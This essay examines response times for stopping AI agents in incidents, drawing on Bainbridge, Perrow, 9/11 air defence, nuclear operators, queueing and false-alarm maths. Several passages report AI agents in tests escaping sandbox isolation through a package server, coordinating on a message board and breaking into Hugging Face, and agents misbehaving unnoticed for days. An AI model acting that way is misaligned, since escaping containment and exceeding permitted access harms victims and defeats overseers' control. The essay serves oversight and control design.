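In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which are often the hardest. Operators must also take over when the automation fails, although they have had little chance to practise. They can't make up for this by watching closely, because people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

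Her argument applies to human review after an automatic stop. If a machine halts every obvious incident, engineers see fewer incidents develop. The incidents it misses will be strange, and the engineers who have to recognise them will have had less experience. Reviewers may also get used to harmless stops and start resetting the system without much thought.

Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost, where a failure develops within seconds and without warning. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't be built. To help operators keep their skills, she suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. An AI company could have its engineers judge a sample of old and invented alerts every week without seeing what the machine had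 decided. It could also require whoever resets a stop to write down what caused it and what has changed since. Nobody would have to write this in 12 seconds, and the requirement might have kept the tests switched off on 7 July.

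## The case for limiting speed and reach in advance

Automatic stops shorten the response time. Engineers can also lengthen the time to irreversible harm, so that even a slow response is fast enough. People who favour this approach consider it a design failure if a company has to halt an agent within minutes to prevent a disaster, because they think the agent should not have had the means to cause one.

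### Ways to limit an agent

Isolation restricts what an agent can reach. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a four-level isolation scale from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). At the lowest level, an agent can connect to anything. At the highest, it has no outside network and its model runs locally. A company that can't go that far can block every connection except those on an approved list.

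Narrow permissions restrict what an agent may do with the things it can reach. An agent that checks invoices doesn't need the power to release money or change a supplier's bank details, as Gulf News points out. Rate limits cap how many actions an agent can take in a given time. A delay postpones an action so that someone can still cancel it.

Staged release means gradually giving an agent new abilities or more freedom to use them. The NCSC suggests running autonomous agents during office hours at first, and overnight or at weekends only after the controls have proved effective. Many of this year's incidents fell on weekends, so this simple measure might have shortened several responses.

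The NCSC also distinguishes three kinds of human oversight, which differ in whether people can respond in time. If people must approve each action beforehand, they can't be too late, because the agent can't act until they answer. If they watch and can intervene, they have to react quickly enough to stop the agent. If nobody reviews the agent's work, there is no human response.

### What a one-hour hold changes

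Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. At 02:00 it corrupts the list of bank accounts, and from 02:20 it sends one payment a minute to the wrong accounts. Nobody can recover a payment once the bank has made it, so the time to irreversible harm is 20 minutes. The company has the 90-minute chain from the invented example at the start, so the stop takes effect at 03:30, after the agent has sent about 70 payments.

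Now suppose the company holds every payment for an hour before passing it to the bank, and a stop also cancels whatever is still waiting. With a hold of length $H$, the timing condition becomes

$$t_{\text{response}} < T_{\text{irreversible}} + H$$

where $T_{\text{irreversible}}$ is the deadline without the hold. The new deadline is 80 minutes, or 03:20. The full chain still misses it by ten minutes, but only about ten payments have gone. If the engineer on call can stop the agent herself, the 30 minutes of escalation disappear, and she finishes with 20 minutes to spare.

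| Response | Payments lost without a hold | Payments lost with a one-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain, 90 minutes | About 70 | About 10 |
| No escalation, 60 minutes | About 40 | None |

Saving all the money in this example requires both the hold and the delegated authority. A rate limit of one payment every ten minutes would further reduce losses under the full chain, to about seven payments without the hold and one with it.

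The hold helps only if the company has correctly listed the actions it can't undo. Payments are easy to list, but copying a file may look routine, and that was the irreversible part of the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone also has to notice the problem before the hold runs out. AISI's agents misbehaved for about three days before anyone there noticed, so an hour's hold would have made no difference. The delay that protected the software project in that case had no time limit, because the agent's code couldn't be added until the maintainer approved it.

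### Perrow's dilemma

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument for changing a dangerous system instead of looking for the right people to run it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he claimed that two properties make serious accidents inevitable in some systems, however well their operators behave.

The first is complex interaction. Parts of the system affect one another in unfamiliar or unplanned sequences, which operators can't see or immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, which means there is no slack between the parts. The process can't be delayed, its steps have to follow in a fixed order, and problems in one part quickly spread to the next.

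In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Because of a reading on another instrument, they also believed there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before someone shut a second valve and stopped the leak. The operators had authority to act throughout, but they misunderstood what was happening.

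Perrow thought that no single arrangement of authority could suit a system with both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction calls for decentralised authority, because when failures combine in a way nobody planned for, the people closest to the equipment have to investigate, and they need the freedom to depart from procedure. Tight coupling calls for centralised authority. There is no time to investigate, and a local repair may upset another part of the system, so everyone has to carry out prescribed steps at once and without argument. An organisation can't easily train the same people to obey immediately and to question what they see.

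| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Either arrangement works (most factories) | Centralise (dams, power grids) |
| **Complex interactions** | Decentralise (universities, research firms) | Neither works well (nuclear plants) |

Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations were more hopeful, because aircraft carriers seemed to switch between hierarchy and local judgement as conditions changed. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and almost any system looks complex after an accident. But the dilemma it describes would explain why the arguments for central and for delegated authority can both be persuasive, since they may be about different properties of the same system.

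### Do systems of AI agents have both properties?

OpenAI's test environment in July clearly had complex interactions. Perrow regarded parts with several functions as one of the main sources of such interactions, and the package server had ended up supplying software, carrying the agents' messages and connecting the agents to the internet.

OpenAI's cyber tests were more loosely coupled than a nuclear reactor. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators can't leave it alone while they think. OpenAI could suspend its tests for a few days in early July with no apparent harm beyond the lost time. Perrow placed research firms in the loosely coupled part of his chart, and an isolated test of AI agents seems to belong there too.

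It stopped belonging there when the agents got out. Hugging Face couldn't pause the attack while its staff worked out what was happening, and every hour brought further losses. An agent that makes payments, trades shares or controls machinery would be tightly coupled to the outside world from the start. Systems of agents can therefore have both properties, but how tightly they are coupled depends largely on what their owners connect them to. Reactor designers have much less choice, because physics determines how a reactor produces heat.

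This is the strongest theoretical reason for advance limits. Isolation, rate limits and holds put slack back into the system, which moves it towards the part of Perrow's chart where people near the problem have time to investigate and use their own judgement. Slack doesn't guarantee that they will judge well, as the responders of 27 June showed.

### Who argues for limits now

The NCSC published advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026 for use until formal guidance is ready, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and to deny it network access by default. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, with credentials that expire as soon as is practical. The NCSC doesn't think instructions to the agent are enough, partly because an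 agent on a long task may lose track of them when it condenses its record of earlier work.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants limits set in advance as well as the ability for people to "pull the plug" at once. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in August that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough". Joint government guidance from May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), went further on one point, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive.

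The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and has no product to sell. But it encourages British organisations to adopt AI agents, including for cyber defence, which gives it a reason to present the risks as manageable.

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, argued for setting limits in advance in an essay on 23 November. He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort for drivers who normally rely on steering and ordinary brakes. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes his rule that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. He doesn't want safety to depend on a model's good behaviour, since models change every few months and exploit any gap in their boundaries. An AWS engineer had taken the same position in January in *Agent Safety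 is a Box* (Brooker, 2026), which argues for putting the controls around the agent.

AWS rents out the computers that agents run on and sells tools for controlling the agents, so Garman was recommending something his company supplies. He published the essay days before AWS's annual conference, and TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) reports that he urged customers not to let fear stop them from using AI. His engineering argument doesn't depend on any of this, but he had a strong commercial reason to prefer building systems better to building fewer of them.

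An essay in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, draws a similar lesson from the incidents. It distinguishes alignment, which makes a model less inclined to do harm, from control, which works from outside the model. The essay argues that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and that extra money would now do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But because controls that contain today's agents may fail on more capable ones, it also disagrees with security specialists who think the problem is already solved.

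The newsletter defends the theory that society can manage AI much as it has managed earlier technologies, and an incident that ordinary precautions could have prevented fits that theory well. But the essay also admits to earlier overconfidence that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that mistake counts against the case for limits.

### When isolation fails

OpenAI meant to isolate its tests, but the agents got out through unknown flaws, and got out again within hours of the repairs. This is the most serious evidence against relying on limits. A company that trusts its sandbox may give agents harder tasks and watch them less closely, which would leave it badly prepared if they got out.

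The isolation wasn't complete, though, because the package server was connected to both the agents and the internet. For particularly risky work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with all the tools downloaded beforehand. The agents could still have taken over a server in such an environment, but they couldn't have reached the internet from it. The newsletter's claim that known methods would have prevented the break-in is therefore plausible, at least for this one route.

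Defenders of limits also recommend several independent layers of protection, so that one unknown flaw is less likely to defeat them all. Suppose each of three layers has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 cases. But if there is also a 1 in 50 chance that a shared weakness, such as one stolen administrator password, defeats all three, the overall risk is slightly more than 1 in 50, or about 20 times higher. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

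Perrow distrusted added safeguards for a related reason. Each one adds another part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, OpenAI's package server let agents get software without open internet access, but the agents escaped through it.

Agents also search for weaknesses, and when they share a message board, only one of them has to find each weakness. The chance of failure therefore rises with the number of agents and the time they have. But each layer takes some time to break, and a monitor or automatic trigger can detect the break. Another layer in July might have lengthened the three days between the agents' escape and the break-in, but OpenAI didn't use those three days.

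### The price of limits, and who pays it

Limits make agents less useful. AISI tested its agents under permissive conditions because a tightly confined test might have missed abilities that matter. Limits can even provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent, as when a missing file prompted the first note on OpenAI's message board. A company that restricts its agents should check that they can still do their work, or tell them what to do when they can't.

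An hour's delay does little harm when an agent is paying a supplier, but it would ruin a defence against a live attack. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that autonomous defence may fall behind AI-enabled attacks, because defenders can't risk breaking the systems they protect. He proposes automating the lowest-risk actions first, many of which only advise a person. This is sensible, but attackers don't worry about breaking those systems, so limits slow defenders more than attackers.

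Rivals create a similar problem. OpenAI says it may have to pace its models' capabilities so that safeguards keep up, which would give competitors a chance to overtake it. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier thinks American companies are at most a few months ahead. He notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released a comparable model, Kimi K3, that anyone can download and use for attacks. If he is right, restricting a powerful model to selected customers would delay attackers' access to similar capabilities by a few months at best.

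His objection is much weaker against limits outside the model. A hospital can sandbox Kimi K3 and narrow its permissions as easily as it can with any other model. The difficulty is with people who don't want limits, because they either mean harm or are in a hurry. For careless companies, the newsletter proposes legal liability for what their agents do and standards for how those agents are run. It acknowledges that neither alignment nor control stops a malicious user, and recommends stronger defences among potential victims for that case.

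Potential victims can set limits without anyone else's agreement. If the Hugging Face credentials that an agent found online had expired after a day, many would probably have been useless by the time the agent found them. A cap on how much private data one account could download in an hour would have slowed the copying, whoever controlled the agents. The attackers gained administrator access, which might have let them remove such a cap, so it would have to run somewhere those administrators couldn't change it.

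## How long human chains of decision take

The four views differ first on the facts of how long it takes a warning to travel up a chain of command and an order to come back down. Investigators have timed one such chain, the American air-defence response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, almost minute by minute.

### The air-defence chain on 11 September

That morning, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control, had to work with NORAD, the military command that defended North American airspace. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, describes their procedure for a hijacking. A controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the report up to FAA headquarters in Washington. A hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter to follow the aircraft. The command centre would seek approval from the office of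 the Secretary of Defense, and the order would then go down NORAD's chain of command. The procedure assumed there would be time for these steps because hijackers wouldn't try to hide the plane or crash it on purpose.

The table follows the warnings about the four hijacked airliners to the air-defence sector that controlled the fighters. Times are local.

| Flight | Controllers suspect a hijacking | Word reaches the top of the FAA | Word reaches the air-defence sector | Crash |
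|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:32 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | About 8:53 | 9:01 (national command centre only) | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | By 9:21, after losing it at 8:56 | 9:25 | 9:34, as a missing aircraft | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

On September 11, 2001, the military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and none of the other three. FAA headquarters knew about American 11 by 8:32 but didn't ask the Pentagon for a fighter. The military got its nine minutes only because controllers in Boston broke procedure and telephoned it directly. The air defense sector's commander then called his general for permission to launch fighters, and the general told him to go ahead and "get authorities later". Even with these shortcuts, the fighters took off about six minutes after the plane had hit the World Trade Center.

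Much of the delay in responding to American 77 came from people not recognising that it had been hijacked. The controller in Indianapolis knew nothing of the events in New York, so when the plane vanished from his screen he thought it had crashed. His centre reported the loss to a regional office at 9:09, and the office took another 15 minutes to tell FAA headquarters. The air defence sector learned that the plane was missing by chance, during a call about something else. It had already launched fighters to look for American 11, because someone at the FAA had mistakenly reported that it was still in the air. The fighters were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

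United 93 is the clearest case of slow escalation, because controllers recognised the hijacking quickly. A controller in Cleveland heard a hijacker mention a bomb at 9:32, and FAA headquarters knew two minutes later. At 9:36 Cleveland offered to call a nearby military base. The FAA's national command centre replied that people much higher up had to make that decision and were working on it. When the command centre raised the matter again with headquarters at 9:49, someone there answered that "everybody just left the room". By the time the plane crashed at 10:03, after its passengers fought the hijackers, headquarters had known about the hijacking for 29 minutes and hadn't asked the military for help.

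### An order that never reached the pilots

Some time between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide asked Vice President Dick Cheney for permission to shoot down an aircraft approaching Washington. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed. Cheney decided in about the time a batter takes to swing, according to his chief of staff. His permission took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the air-defence sector, which received it at 10:31 as an instant message. Officers there didn't pass it on to the pilots because they were unsure what it meant or how the pilots should act on it. At 10:39 Cheney wrongly told the Secretary of Defense that the pilots had their instructions.

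The 9/11 Commission estimates that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had not crashed. Permission to fire would have come 8 to 18 minutes too late, even if the sector had passed it on at once. NORAD officials maintained that they would have shot the plane down, but the Commission doubted it because the sector first heard of the hijacking at 10:07 and didn't know where the plane was.

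A faster chain of command would also have had dangers. At about 10:30, officials heard that another hijacked aircraft was a few miles from the White House, and Cheney again gave permission to attack. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter, and if the chain had worked as he thought it did, its survival would have depended on a pilot recognising it in time.

A second group of fighters did get permission to fire. Their commander had contacted the Secret Service, which relayed instructions from the White House, and his pilots began taking off at 10:42, free to decide for themselves whether to fire. This route avoided the delays in NORAD's chain of command. But NORAD's headquarters didn't know these fighters were in the air, so two groups of armed aircraft flew over the same city under different rules.

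### The order to ground every aircraft

The same agency gave two other orders that morning much faster. At about 9:25, a manager at the FAA's command centre asked headquarters whether it wanted to stop all take-offs nationwide. The command centre gave the order itself while the executives were still discussing it, and this was the first national ground stop in American history, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021). At 9:42 the command centre learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 did so without an accident.

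It was Sliney's first day in the post. At a hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004), he testified that he believed he had the authority because his job was to keep the national airspace safe. He had already stopped take-offs along most of the East Coast, so he saw a national stop as an extension of a familiar measure. Monte Belger, who had been the FAA's acting deputy head, agreed that Sliney hadn't needed permission. The command centre ordered smaller ground stops every day.

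The contrast supports delegated authority, but the two kinds of order differed in other ways too. Sliney's order to land could be reversed, unlike a shoot-down. It went through one organisation's ordinary channels to pilots used to obeying controllers, whereas a request for fighters had to cross into another organisation. He also didn't have to work out which aircraft were dangerous, because he was grounding all of them. A broad stop can save the time needed to identify the threat, provided people can easily reverse it.

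In hindsight, the grounding orders look more effective than they were. They may have kept other hijackers on the ground, but they didn't save any of the four hijacked flights. All four planes were in the air by 8:42, more than 40 minutes before the ground stop, and the hijackers had no intention of obeying an order to land. If the crashes had turned out to be unconnected accidents, people might now remember Sliney as the manager who panicked on his first day.

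His command centre also failed at a simpler task. At 9:07 Boston asked it to get a warning to pilots to secure their cockpits, and the Commission found no evidence that it did so. Sliney testified that the request never reached him. A colleague had taken over his telephone that morning so that Sliney could concentrate on air traffic. Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, began warning his flights on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached United 93 four minutes before the hijackers attacked, and the puzzled captain asked him to confirm it.

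The FAA gave its centres direct lines to NORAD soon after the attacks. An incident nearly three years later, which Sliney described to the hearing, showed that this wasn't enough, because delegated authority saves no time if the person who holds it doesn't know they have it. An unidentified aircraft was approaching New York, and NORAD asked Sliney whether he was requesting military intervention. He wasn't sure that he could. NORAD and FAA headquarters took several minutes to agree that he had the authority, and by then the plane, which turned out to be on a civilian photography flight, had gone past.

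### How much time nuclear operators get

Operators in a nuclear control room don't have to ask anyone before they act on an alarm, so their response times show roughly how long people take without escalation. Plant designers need to know these times to decide which safety measures to automate and which to leave to a person. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) sets a test for making that decision.

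An earlier draft shows how the test works. The designer starts with the time from the fault until the plant would exceed a safety limit, then subtracts the wait for the first alarm and the time the equipment needs to take effect:

$$t_{\text{available}} = t_{\text{limit}} - t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{equipment}}$$

The remaining time has to cover a fixed period for the operators to recover from their surprise, check what the automatic systems have done and plan a response, plus at least 45 seconds for each control that an operator has to move. The draft set the fixed period at 5 minutes for fairly common faults, 10 for infrequent ones and 20 for the rarest and most severe. If the time available is too short, the plant must do the job automatically.

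Suppose a plant would reach its limit 15 minutes after a fault. The alarm takes one minute and the equipment takes two, which leaves the operators 12 minutes. If they must move four controls, the designer may rely on them for a common fault, where they need 8 minutes (5 + 3), but not for an infrequent fault, where they need 13.

In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) compared the draft's fixed periods with the response times of real crews. They watched 24 teams from three utilities deal with ten faults in a simulator and measured the time to the first meaningful action, usually from the first alarm.

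| Fault | Typical team (geometric mean) | Slow team (95th percentile) | Period allowed in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged fuel | 7 seconds | 22 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Loss of outside power | 12 seconds | 55 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Steam relief valve fails open | 89 seconds | 5 min 50 s | 10 minutes |
| Condenser tube leak | 75 seconds | 5 min 22 s | 5 minutes |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 3 min 5 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 minutes |

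The draft gave operators more time for more serious faults, but the teams reacted fastest to the most serious one. Their speed depended on how clearly the instruments showed what was wrong. Damaged fuel set off an unmistakable alarm, but someone had to walk to a back panel and read a temperature recorder to find the faulty relief valve. The slow teams took about four times as long as typical teams to react to the relief valve and the tube leak.

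Operators would probably take longer to respond in a real emergency than these times suggest. These operators knew something would go wrong, and eight teams reacted to one fault before its alarm sounded. They worked in groups of four or five, while a real control room usually had two or three people per reactor. A quick first action could also be incomplete, since limited data suggested that operators left out more than 5 per cent of the required steps.

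The size of the groups matters because any member could act. As Beare and colleagues point out, a team of four has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one person of above-average speed. Such a team responds as fast as its quickest member, whereas a chain has to wait for everyone in it. Suppose each of four people takes more than five minutes on one occasion in ten, independently of the others. All four will be slow only once in 10,000 cases, but at least one will be slow, and delay a chain that needs all four, 34 per cent of the time. The team's real advantage is smaller, because people in one room can all be misled by the same instruments, so their delays are not independent.

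### What regulators accept as proof

According to the NRC, the draft's writers acknowledged that they lacked adequate data for its periods but thought designers needed some rule. In 1995 the NRC's staff proposed using a later edition to settle the general question of when operators need more time. The NRC's advisory committee objected that it couldn't review the technical basis. The agency closed the question in 2000 without adding any requirement. The NRC's *Item B-17* explains that better training, simulators of each plant and new emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. The new procedures start from symptoms, so operators can begin to respond before identifying the fault.

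Regulators still want proof in individual cases. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a plant at Salem, New Jersey, whose owner had changed how operators switched the emergency cooling from one water supply to another. The switch took more than ten manual actions, and the owner assumed the operators had 11.3 minutes to complete it. The NRC found too little evidence that they could do so in the hardest case, when a valve failed to close by itself. The simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so the crews' timed trials had left it out. The owner also hadn't allowed for operators' mistakes. The NRC's reviewers typically ask what the operators need to see, how they will get to the equipment, and how long they would take to recover from an error.

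The agency also doesn't let a plant's owner count a manual action as a substitute for the automatic protection of a safety limit. Under the American Nuclear Society's standard, operators may perform a safety task only if a single wrong movement wouldn't take the plant beyond its design requirements. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track response times for manual actions.

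An AI company could use the same method, but it would need its own time limits. For each kind of incident, it would estimate the time to irreversible harm, subtract the delays in its monitors and stopping tools, and show through trials that its staff can respond in the time left. If they can't, the company would have to automate the stop or restrict the agent more tightly. The time to irreversible harm is difficult to estimate because nobody can calculate how soon an agent will find a stolen password, whereas reactor designers can calculate how fast water drains from a tank.

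### How quickly on-call engineers respond

The published evidence on how quickly on-call staff at AI organisations respond comes from single incidents. Acknowledging an alert seems to take much less time than stopping the system. In September, OpenAI's reviewers picked up an alert within minutes, but the company needed about two and a half hours more to stop the run. A company that reports only how quickly its staff acknowledge alerts therefore leaves out the time taken to stop the system, which matters more.

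*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more useful measure for AI in power grids, hospitals and other essential services: the time from detection to containment. This would have included those two and a half hours, but not the 11 days before OpenAI's alert in July, because it starts only at detection. Companies would need to publish both the time to detection and the time from detection to containment.

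### Why a single decision-maker slows under load

A chain of command that is fast enough for one incident can still fail when two happen at once. At about 8:55 a.m. on 11 September 2001, a manager in New York tried to tell the FAA's regional managers that hijackers had taken a second plane, but they were discussing the first one and refused to be disturbed.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how sharp this effect can be. If alerts arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour and one person can settle $\mu$ per hour, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the decision is

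$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Someone who needs ten minutes per alert can settle 6 an hour. If 3 arrive per hour, she settles each one an average of 20 minutes after it arrives. At 5 per hour the average rises to an hour, and at 5.9 to ten hours. She works at the same speed throughout, but as arrivals increase she has less spare time to clear the backlog that forms when several alerts arrive close together.

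The averages don't show how long the slowest alerts take. At 5 alerts an hour, about 61 per cent take longer than 30 minutes, and one in twenty takes longer than three hours.

The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently, that handling times vary randomly around the ten-minute average (following an exponential distribution), and that the person takes alerts in order and never rests. The ten-hour figure is a long-run average, and at 5.9 arrivals an hour the queue would need months of unbroken load to settle there. On an eight-hour shift that began with no backlog, an alert arriving at the end would take roughly 80 minutes, which would still be too slow for many incidents.

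The next table shows what a company could gain by changing the arrangement. One in ten alerts is "serious" and goes to the front of the queue, without interrupting the alert already being handled.

| Arrangement | Mean time at 5 alerts an hour | Mean time at 5.9 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One person, in order of arrival | 60 minutes | 10 hours |
| Someone else settles half the alerts first | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |
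| One person, serious alerts first: serious | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| One person, serious alerts first: the rest | 65 minutes | 11 hours |
| Two people sharing one queue | 12 minutes | 13 minutes |

A second person helps far more than one might expect, because the two rarely fall behind at the same time. But both need full authority, because if the second has to check each decision with the first, every decision still waits for the same person.

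Sorting alerts by severity works almost as well for the serious ones, if they are labelled correctly. A serious alert with the wrong label waits as long as the less serious ones, whether that is one hour or eleven. The on-call staff on 27 June would probably have put their alert in the slow queue.

Real alerts also come in bursts, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. If twelve alerts arrive together, one person needs two hours to decide on them all. But alerts with a common cause may need only one decision. Sliney's single order covered 4,500 aircraft. Likewise, a responder who can halt every run of one kind at once could clear most of the queue, if she recognises what the alerts have in common.

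### Do drills shorten chains?

The evidence is thin and mixed. In the simulator study, more experienced teams responded faster, but the link was weak. All the teams had already trained for the job, so the study couldn't compare them with beginners. A team that was quick with one fault was only slightly more likely to be quick with the next.

On 11 September, the parts of the chain that had practised seem to have done better. FAA managers testified that staff at the control centres had annual refresher training on hijackings, and those centres got word of United 93 to headquarters in two minutes. The 9/11 Commission's staff found little or no such training at headquarters and the command centre, and witnesses disagreed about who the hijack coordinator was that day. The officials disputed this account at the hearing. Even if it is accurate, practice can't explain the whole difference, because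 headquarters also had harder decisions to make.

People can also learn the wrong timing from drills. NORAD had held exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons, but the planners assumed the planes would come from abroad, leaving time to identify them and launch fighters. When Boston telephoned about American 11, staff at the sector first asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". Salem's operators had rehearsed switching water supplies with a valve that always worked.

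The RAND exercises of 2025 can't settle how long decisions take in an AI emergency, because they didn't time a real chain of command. A company could time its own chain for much less money. It could page the staff without warning on a Saturday night, show them records from a real incident, and time each of the five steps until a test agent had stopped. In some drills the on-call engineer would need a director's approval, and in others she could stop the agent herself. The difference in response time would show how much delay escalation adds. The company should also include records of harmless activity, or its engineers will learn to stop the agent every time.

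## Which costs more, a late stop or a false one

An engineer who stops every agent that sets off an alert will rarely act too late, but most of her stops may be false. Whether she should accept that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often alerts are correct.

### The threshold for stopping

A responder with an alert in front of her can stop the run now or let it continue while she investigates. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $F$ the cost of a false stop, and $D$ the harm she avoids by stopping now instead of after the investigation. If she stops, she loses $F$ only when there was no danger, so her average loss is $(1-p)F$. If she waits, it is $pD$. She should stop at once if

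$$pD > (1-p)F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{F}{F+D}$$

Suppose a false stop wastes 1 million dollars of computing, and waiting would let a dangerous agent do 50 million dollars of extra harm. Stopping then has the lower expected cost if the chance that the agent is dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The responder should stop the run even if she is 97 per cent sure that nothing is wrong.

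$D$ is only the harm done while she investigates, so it depends on how fast the incident moves. If waiting added just 1 million dollars of harm, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and she would usually do better to investigate first.

### How often an alert is true

Most alerts about rare events are false, so even two per cent can be a hard threshold to reach. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 99 per cent of the dangerous runs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alerts would be true.

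An automatic full stop at every alert therefore fails the test, even though the detector is accurate. A pause that costs $50,000 passes because its threshold is only 0.1 per cent.

| Response to every alert | Threshold | Cost of false stops in a million runs | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop (1 million dollars) | 2% | 10 billion dollars | 5 billion dollars |
| Pause (50,000 dollars) | 0.1% | 0.5 billion dollars | 5 billion dollars |

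This assumes the pause prevents as much harm as the full stop, so the pause also has to halt anything the agent has started elsewhere.

The pause gives the responder time to look for more evidence without letting the harm grow. If a second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, a run that fails both has about a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, which easily justifies the full stop. A second check that relies on the same evidence adds much less.

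The first step should therefore disrupt little and be easy to reverse, as in OpenAI's rule that staff pause a run if they can't clear it within thirty minutes. Companies also have to keep restarts simple. If every restart needed a week of meetings, a pause might be as disruptive as a full stop, and engineers would have good reason to avoid it.

### Where the formula fails

The answer depends on what share of runs is dangerous, which nobody knows. The next table varies that share and keeps the detector and costs the same.

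| Share of runs that are dangerous | Chance that an alert is true | Full stop | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | Not worthwhile | Roughly breaks even |

A clean record doesn't prove that incidents are too rare to justify the full stop. A company that has completed 10,000 runs without an incident can be 95 per cent confident only that the true incident rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an alert would have a 3 per cent chance of being true, which is enough to justify the stop. The company might also have overlooked an incident, and a new model might behave differently from the one used in those runs.

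The formula also gives no useful answer when the possible harm has no limit. As $D$ grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so even a very weak alert would justify a stop, whatever losses the stop caused. That can't be right for a stop that could itself kill people, such as a long power cut. A pause that causes little loss avoids most of this difficulty, because the responder only has to know that $D$ is much larger than $F$.

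A false stop can do harm beyond wasting computing time. After thousands of false alarms, responders may start dismissing alerts without checking them, including the true ones.

### False missile warnings

American missile-warning crews have dealt with rare dangers and frequent false alarms for decades. NORAD, the air-defence command, combines data from satellites and radars and sends it to other command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of formal conference that officers held to assess warnings, and counts those held between January 1979 and June 1980.

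| Conference | Who takes part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None |

Duty officers held about seven conferences a day, and no attack ever came. Calling the president each time would have been unworkable. The lowest level of conference had little downside, so they could use it freely.

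The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was one of the hardest to dismiss. Simulated attack data got into NORAD's live system, and the false attack appeared at all four main command posts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Sources disagree about the timing. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the decision not to retaliate six minutes after these precautions, when satellites had failed to confirm the attack. But according to another National Security Archive publication, eight minutes after the missiles appeared on its screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander reported that his staff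 couldn't reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980).

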